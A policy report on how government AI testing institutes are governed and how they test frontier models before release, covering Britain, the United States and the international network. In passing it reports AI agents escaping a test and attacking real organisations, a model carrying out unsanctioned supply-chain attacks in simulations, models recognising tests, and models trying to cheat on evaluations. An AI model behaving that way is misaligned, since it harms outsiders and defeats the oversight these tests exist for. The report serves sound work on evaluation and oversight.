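The institute already had one direct connection to the prime minister. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She divided her time between the two jobs. She could take a warning to the prime minister without going through several layers of officials. But her role as adviser included helping the country benefit from AI, which also gave her a reason to be optimistic.

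CAISSI formally answers to the head of NIST and through him to the commerce secretary, but the White House seems to have become involved during 2026. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, around April the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

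Critics fear that political appointees could alter or soften findings about cyber-attacks or biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. An unnamed official, explaining the White House's reasons, told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

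Both readings could be right, since the centre could gain money and lose the freedom to publish. The reported timing gives the critics some support. If Kratsios and Cairncross were helping to run the centre from the spring, they were already involved when Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped. However, the centre also lost two directors in those months, and a small staff without settled leadership could stop publishing without being told to. The accounts also come largely from unnamed officials. A larger budget and a return to publishing would be good evidence for the optimists, but neither had appeared by early November.

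The informality is a problem whichever reading is right, because a formal transfer would produce an order that Congress could request and name an official it could question. In October the president also gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the job of coordinating federal AI work. A senator who wanted to know why a report had not appeared could reasonably ask Clayton, Kratsios, Cairncross, Raman or the commerce secretary, and each could refer the senator to one of the others.

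### Staff conflicts of interest

An institute can hardly avoid hiring from labs. UK AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and several of its leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

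None of this is evidence of bias, and former insiders may know better than anyone where a lab's tests are weak. But shares kept from a lab job, or the prospect of returning to one, can be worth far more than a civil service salary, so the institute needs rules about both. Staff should declare their holdings and sell any in companies they test. They should stay out of tests of a recent employer, and wait for a set period before joining a lab whose unreleased models they have seen.

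A dispute at another British body shows what to ask about conflicts of interest. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called the role a global lobbying job and the conflict of interest "clear". She asked the AI minister what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve.

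Those questions would be more pressing at a testing institute. ARIA might learn about a rival's research plans, but testers may learn how to defeat the safeguards on a rival's unreleased model. Recusal is also a poor remedy for the head and the chair. So few labs build frontier models that a chair who stepped aside whenever one of those labs came up would miss much of the work.

### The duty to publish

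UK AISI publishes a good deal, including a report on trends in frontier AI, its research agenda and its testing software. Its founding document refers to "publicly accountable evaluations". But the institute or its ministers could reverse the policy of publishing, and they also choose which results to release.

One simple check is to compare the number of models tested with the number of results published. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A committee could ask for the full list, including when each model was tested, whether a report followed and, if not, why. Where the lab's commercial secrets or national security prevent a full report, the institute could still publish its conclusion. For example, it could say that testers got past a model's safeguards but not explain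 how.

CAISI's silence shows why an institute needs a rule requiring it to publish. The centre stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, and had not resumed by early November 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has also withheld the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre judged its findings too dangerous to release, had too few people to finish the reports, or was told to stop. A duty to publish would have required it to give a reason when the first report was late.

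### Scrutiny by a legislature

British parliamentarians have paid the institute a lot of attention. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that peers raised an urgent question when Burnham abolished the science department. Lionel Tarassenko said that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, about three generations of frontier models, and asked how the institute would keep its momentum. The minister pointed to the new AI minister, who attends cabinet. After OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments from labs were still enough.

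MPs have found it harder to meet the institute itself. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet it for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. The institute went almost two months without confirming a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

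The institute was changing its department and its director that summer, so disorganisation may explain the delay. Still, the episode makes Rost's "adequate" rating for accountability look slightly generous, because that rating relies partly on committee scrutiny. Commons committees mostly follow government departments, so moving an institute between departments can also leave it unclear which committee is responsible for it. Parliament should name one committee, and the institute should agree to appear before it at fixed intervals. Some hearings would have to be private, since a committee that sees only published results cannot judge what the institute withheld.

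Congress has stronger tools, because it decides the centre's funding and can pass a law requiring it to publish. By early November, Congress had been asking questions for about three months, and the reports had not returned. Legislators who want an answer may have to attach a condition to the next budget.

### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

Most countries will not build an institute on the scale of Britain's. These four placed theirs inside or beside an existing organisation, which saves money and time.

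| Country | Host and ministry | Budget | Legal basis | Powers over labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Through the host agency | Government decision, 2024 | None; it works on guidance and test methods |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Through the host institute | Launched in 2024; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | None of its own; the ministry enforces the Act |
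| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with the digital ministry's media and technology agency | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 | Government designation, 2024 | None; it does research and testing |
| Canada | The innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Government decision, 2024 | None; it does research and testing |

South Korea has the best legal basis, but its Act only permits the science minister to run a safety institute and does not require it. The institute also remains part of a research body that the ministry funds, and a statute helps with independence only if it includes provisions on independence.

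Singapore's institute is the most independent of ministers, since its researchers work at a university. The government still funds it, so the funding agreement is the first document to request, to check whether the funder can block a publication.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes an office inside the ministry that handles policy and international relations, while other bodies run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research manages projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses, 13 of them so far. A minister would find it harder to steer the projects that researchers propose than those the government chooses.

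The Canadian institute, also called CAISI, has an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere to work together on safety research and testing. The institute is part of the innovation ministry, which exists partly to help such companies grow, so a critical report on one of them would come from within the same ministry. Any country with an AI lab of its own faces this difficulty.

### Closeness and distance

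An institute near the centre of government can get classified information about weapons, and a minister will hear its warning in time to act on it. Labs may cooperate more readily with a body that has the prime minister's attention. An institute further from government is easier to believe, especially for opposition parties, foreign governments and labs that suspect ministers of favouring a rival.

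An institute can have close access to government without being controlled by it. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, works closely with the Treasury and has a legal right to the government information it needs. The law also requires it to publish its forecasts, and the chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. An AI institute could likewise sit in the Cabinet Office and see secret intelligence, while a statute stopped ministers from editing its reports or removing its director at will.

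If a government will accept only one of the eight safeguards, the duty to publish is probably the best choice. Ministers could still cut the institute's budget or replace its head, but outsiders would see what the institute had found just beforehand.

The comparison with economic forecasting fails in one respect, because a lab that works with an institute voluntarily can refuse to hand over its next model, while the Treasury cannot refuse to hand over its figures. Labs may therefore stop inviting an institute to test their models if it must publish embarrassing results. A government that wants both publication and access has to either settle in advance what the institute may publish about each model or give it a legal right to test.

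## Arranging government tests of models before release

Pre-deployment testing is testing of a model by someone outside the lab before release. An institute with no legal right to do this has to negotiate access with each lab, and the terms of the agreement limit what its testers can find. The lab keeps control of the model and decides whether and when to release it, while the institute controls the tests and, if it negotiated well, the publication of the results.

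Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's evaluation of the model is a useful case because the institute published its main results and their limits. The table lists the choice at each step and what outsiders can learn about it from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Step | Choice | Who makes it | Public information on Mythos Preview |
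|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Which risks to test for, and who may publish | Lab and institute | None |
| Version | An early copy or one nearly ready for release | Lab | The model's name |
| Safeguards | On, reduced or off | Lab, at the institute's request | None |
| Time | Days of access before release | Lab | None |
| Tests | Tasks, number of attempts and computing budget | Institute | Detailed |
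| Report to the lab | How much detail, and whether the lab can ask for changes | Institute, within the agreement | None |
| Lab's response | Fix, delay, restrict or release | Lab | None |
| Publication | How much to release, and when | Institute, within the agreement | Results, limits and advice for organisations |

### The agreement

The AI Security Institute says its voluntary arrangements with labs include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026, and collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI.

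The American centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, so labs that sign such agreements can expect the terms to change with the government's priorities.

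An official drafting an agreement should settle four points in writing:

- which risks the institute may test for
- what the lab must tell the institute if it changes the model afterwards
- what the institute may publish without the lab's consent
- who is responsible if a model under test harms an outsider

The publication clause belongs in the first draft because it is much harder to get agreed after a test has gone badly. The clause on harm to outsiders covers a real risk. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, as it does deliberately to find out what models can do. It has since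 tightened the security of its tests.

### Which version, and with what safeguards

Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If the institute tests an early checkpoint, the lab has time to act on the findings, but it will also keep training the model, so the released version may be more capable than the one tested. Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results but leaves less time to fix problems. The lab decides which version to provide, although a government can state a preference. In August 2026 the White House reportedly asked companies for versions as close to release as possible.

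Testing can continue after the first report. After publishing its pre-deployment results for Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint of the model and issued updated results. An agreement can make retesting routine by requiring the lab to report any further training and letting the institute repeat a small set of tests.

Which safeguards the tested model should have is a separate decision. If a model refuses to help with a cyber-attack, testers still do not know whether it could have carried out the attack, and someone who later finds a way past the refusal will have the model's full ability. Developers therefore frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST reports. The institute also needs the version that customers will use, because testers can check whether the safeguards work only on that version.

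### The time and the tests

The lab sets the release date, so it also decides how long the testers get. A short deadline, like a small budget, can make a model look weaker than it is.

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

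Each challenge tests particular skills separately, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

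Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If three succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Those three successes are much firmer evidence that the model can do the task at all, which matters more because an attacker can keep trying.

UK AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) in each attempt. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expects it would have done better with more tokens. The published score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of the model's full ability.

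The simulation was also easier than a real network in some ways. It had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to their network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

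Models can recognise tests, so a clean result does not prove that a model is safe. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its own alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and a model that only exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have solved a hard task. Testers should therefore read through the successful attempts before they report a new capability.

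### The report to the lab and the lab's response

The institute usually needs to write two reports, a detailed one for the lab and a shorter one for everyone else. The lab's engineers have to know exactly how the testers got past a safeguard to repair it, but publishing those details would be dangerous.

A sensible agreement gives the lab a few days to point out factual errors in the report but leaves the wording and conclusions to the institute. The lab's corrections can make the report more accurate, but a test loses most of its independence if the lab can veto the conclusions. The agreement also asks the lab to reply in writing on what it will fix before release.

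The lab then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the launch, limit who gets the model, or release it as planned. Anthropic reportedly released Fable 5 and Mythos as planned, which prompted the call in the House of Lords for a power to delay launches.

A ban on releasing any model whose safeguards testers can beat would probably be too strict. It might stop every release, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for getting past the best-defended systems. Officials would learn more by asking how much skill and time the testers needed, and whether the lab made the same attack harder before release. Neither answer is public for Fable 5 or Mythos.

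### What the public sees

The published account of the Mythos Preview tests includes the scores, the limits of the tests and some advice on basic security. It does not cover what the institute told Anthropic or what Anthropic changed, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the company responded well.

Outside tests are still useful because their results can differ from the lab's own. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September 2026, after the model's release, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which compromise software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both reports can be true, since a model can improve on most tests and get worse on one. Customers who read only OpenAI's summary would not have known to ask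 about these attacks.

American results are harder to find, since CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports. The next stage of American testing is more secretive still.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It lets companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft, whose signing Trump called off in May, would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and that the final version also added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult.

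The part on testing is section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
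3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before attackers can use similar models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a lab planned to give a group of banks access on 1 October, the government could have the model from 1 September, even if the public launch were in November. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab that offered three days would still comply with the order.

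The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. Testing for other dangers still depends on the separate agreements that CAISI signed with labs.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, has the final say after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The wording is somewhat unclear about how much the director decides. The sentence giving the director the final say directly follows the one on setting the threshold, but under a later clause "the Federal Government" determines whether a particular model meets it. The usual reading is that the director both sets the threshold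 and determines which models meet it.

The order also directs officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A lab could therefore learn that its model exceeds the threshold without learning which results led to that finding, and this would make the problem harder to fix.

### The August framework

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which labs would take part in the tests. On 3 August a White House official said it was final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

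The next day, staff from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies went to Washington to read the framework. They could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so companies have been working largely from memory. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and it does not appear to have done so by early December.

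What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the August briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account:

- **Scope.** The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It defines neither of those last two terms clearly.
- **Security.** The government stores each model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it, and keeps detailed logs of access.
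- **Reviewers.** Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- **Open models.** The framework excludes them, and it does not restrict them after release.

One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A large lab with staff in Washington can call someone to ask what the definition covers, but a smaller lab may not know whom to call. Companies that did not attend the briefings have not seen the text. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs also fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the document, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

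Leaving out open models may matter more for security than the vague definitions do. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot recall it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a capability the government reviews in a closed model could reach everyone through an open model that nobody had to submit, about half a year later. The exclusion does avoid a practical problem, since many leading open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA.

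### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside technical expert can catch a mistake.

If the NSA wrongly designates a model, the lab may lose up to 30 days. Wrongly clearing a model is worse, because one with serious hacking ability would be released without the review. It is also harder to discover, because outsiders would have no way to know that the model had come close to the threshold.

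Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for a government sponsor. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the labs whose models they would assess. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable.

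Combining the two roles is common and can work. The Food and Drug Administration does both for medical devices, but manufacturers can read its requirements and challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's standard is secret, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Liu's objection is therefore strong here, though it would be weak against many ordinary regulators.

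The proposed assessors would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. They are independent of the labs, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them. If the NSA director wanted a particular answer, a centre that relied on the department for its income would find it hard to object. An assessor funded by another department, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would be somewhat freer to disagree.

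The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Early access is valuable because a company that gets a strong hacking model first can find and fix its own weaknesses before rivals or criminals can look for them. Without published criteria, a water company that the government turned down could not tell whether it had failed a security requirement or lacked connections. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is also unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, would qualify.

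### The case for secrecy

The White House has not given a public reason for withholding the framework, but there is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the process secret. If labs knew the test questions, they could train models to pass them, deliberately or by accident. A realistic hacking test may rely on weaknesses in systems that people still use, or on intelligence about how foreign states attack, so publishing the test would help attackers. An adversary could even learn from the threshold which abilities worry the United States most. Labs also need to know that a rival or a foreign spy will not get hold of an unreleased model.

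Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts much of this. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's cyber expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology. He still asked the White House to let the government's AI testing centre publish its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers and businesses had learned from them about security flaws in Chinese models.

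These arguments support keeping the benchmarks, the threshold and the models secret, but they are much weaker for the procedure. An exam board keeps its questions secret until the day, but it publishes who can sit the exam, who marks it and how to appeal. The White House could publish which office a lab should contact, who reviews models, how long each stage takes and how it chooses trusted partners, without revealing the tests. The order requires a classified benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

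### What voluntary access means in practice

Under a voluntary arrangement, a lab can refuse to provide a model, but it rarely needs to, because it can limit the testing instead. It can send the model only a few days before launch, which leaves the testers no time for long tests. It can keep the safeguards on, limit how many questions the testers may ask, or exclude a subject such as biological weapons. It can still truthfully announce that a government institute tested the model before release.

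The order does not require the lab or the government to disclose a refusal or a restriction, and Britain has no such requirement either. The European Union's regulator is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law.

An institute can close much of the gap itself by publishing a short entry for every model it asks to test. The entry would give the date of the request, the date the model arrived and how many days before release that was, whether the lab reduced the safeguards, and any subject the lab excluded. None of this reveals how the model works or how to misuse it, so a lab that objected would have to explain why the dates were sensitive.

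Companies can also be under pressure to grant voluntary access, because governments have other powers over them. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned, according to Forlini. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model the same month. Both companies could see from the export controls that refusing might have consequences, even without a law requiring access.

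The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The public would benefit if officials used this pressure to get a dangerous flaw fixed. But they could also use it to get a cheaper government contract or to favour a friendlier lab. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, because the framework is unpublished and the benchmarks are classified.

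## Making tests comparable across countries

Even with good access to a model, an institute can produce a score that is of little use in other countries. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same set of school maths problems. Singapore recorded 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. If a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons produced a gap that size, the model could be over one government's threshold and under another's.

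Comparable results would also save work. *Safer together*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site before the Network's first meeting, suggests that institutes could recognise each other's safety evaluations, so that a lab would not have to repeat the same test in every country. A government can rely on a foreign result only if it knows how the institute got it.

### Why institutes disagree about the same model

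According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the maths gap arose because the three teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. They found this by exchanging code and logs and reading the model's answers together. A model that solves a problem correctly can still be marked wrong if it reaches the length limit before giving its answer, or gives the answer in a form the scoring program does not recognise. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

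Differences in prompts caused a gap in scores that debugging could not remove. On a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the same model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team told the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get.

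The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models each tried 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that reports the average success rate will score it 20% on such tasks, while an institute that gives credit for any success in ten attempts will score it about 89%.

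AI agents' test results also depend on the tools and simulated computers that testers build for them. In the same exercise, faults such as missing files turned up in 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed. A simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept search terms that work on the real site, which hindered agents that used them.

Translation adds its own problems. Canadian testers found that agents working in Farsi on harmless tasks resisted hidden malicious instructions better than agents working in English. They suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and they expect the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Laws can also differ between countries. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian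 team judged the responses in a Canadian context, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so the question no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law.

Institutes often use a second AI model, the judge, to mark the answers, because people are slow and expensive. Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In a typical disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. AI judges tend to be more lenient than people, but in the exercise on agents both judges were stricter than the human markers in Mandarin. Because leniency varies, an institute has to have people check a sample in each language rather than take a fixed amount off every score.

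### The Network and its joint tests

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and the membership has not changed since. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it does not commit members to share anything.

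Joint testing began before the launch. The tests were mainly meant to find out how institutes could work together, and anyone could download most of the models tested.

| Exercise | Members taking part | Models tested | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | The US, the UK and Singapore, with input from others | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and performance in 14 languages | Small differences in method moved scores by several points |
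| Languages, June 2025 | All except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | On average, 85% of one model's responses were acceptable and 74% of the other's |
| Agents, July 2025 | All except the US | Two models on fraud and data leaks, two on hacking | Fraud and leaks in nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks | On fraud and leaks, one model passed 46% of tasks and the other 23% |

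For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, they were weaker in English than in other languages. Singapore ran the tests, and each institute marked the responses in languages its staff could read. A single institute would have struggled to find expert speakers of Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean.

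The low pass rates for agents combine different kinds of failure. An agent failed if it helped with a fraud, refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The French institute concluded that a single overall pass rate is extremely hard to interpret and that testers should report each kind of task separately. Each language also had only 156 tasks, each run once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

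Britain led the work on hacking, and the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran tests alongside it. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. The choice of task set had the largest effect, while rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) worsened the results of one of the two models. That model is labelled Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the summary.

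In 2025, the Network found that doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving near 100 million tokens. If the Network had set a fixed limit based on its finding, members would now be underestimating the most capable models. Seah and colleagues instead recommend trying different limits on a comparable model before each evaluation, which is slower but does not go out of date.

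### The change of name in December 2025

The Network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name after a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the official reason was that the Network's priorities had evolved and the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Britain became the coordinator, which means it helps shape the members' work but has no authority over them. The American institute had been the first chair, as NIST announced at the launch.

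Sceptics saw the network's new name as another case of a government body dropping the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done that year. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) grouped the change with those earlier ones, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described it as a change of mandate as well as name.

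The Network's work since then gives the sceptics some support. The 2025 exercises were about crime, fraud, leaks and hacking. The guidance members agreed in 2026 is about measuring what models can do, and the Network now describes its purpose largely in terms of trust and adoption. A more charitable explanation is that ten governments with different politics found measurement easiest to agree on. Better measurement also helps anyone worried about safety, provided the members go on to measure dangerous things.

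### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on automated evaluations and five open questions. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of this would be uncontroversial in any laboratory science. The members could not agree on how flexible a template for reporting results should be. This matters because two reports are much easier to compare if both give the same details in the same places.

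More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for outside organisations that test models. Its main rule on comparability is to mark every model the same way but let the purpose of the test determine how similar the prompts should be. If an official wants to know which of two models has the more dangerous hacking abilities, testers should find the best prompts for each one. They should keep the prompts and settings fixed if the official wants to know whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another.

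Testers who adjust their prompts need to do so on separate questions from those used for the reported score. Otherwise they may find wording that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The guidance suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, refining the prompts on 70–80% of the set, and saving the other 20–30% for the final result. With a set of 100 tasks, that might leave 22 for the final result. If the model solved half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide to settle most disagreements between institutes. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and institutes with small sets of expensive tasks will often need a different split.

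Testers should also record the exact version of the model, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and which company's computers ran it. The company matters because hosts can run the same open model in ways that noticeably change its abilities, so two institutes that think they are testing the same model may in practice be testing different ones.

The guidance leaves out much of what matters for frontier risks, including attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, although the 2024 mission statement listed this as an example of joint work for members. Two institutes that follow the guidance could therefore get the same score and still disagree about whether it is a reason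 to worry.

The members have started to address some of these gaps. Around the time of the Seoul meeting, Singapore published a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, and France published one on what to test first when money is short. The AI Security Institute says the next round of shared guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### Whether the Network has become nominal

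Rost judged the Network's role increasingly nominal without the United States in its joint tests. Similar doubts arose within days of the Network's launch, when Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the American institute's future would hold back cooperation.

The United States helped lead the pilot but took no part in the later exercises on languages and agents. It remains in the Network. American representatives attended the directors' meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the hacking tests published that month used American code for one of their two task sets. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting that December. The guidance of July 2026 builds on draft American guidelines, which NIST had opened for public comment until the end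 of March, and refers testers to a joint British and American paper on how to analyse logs.

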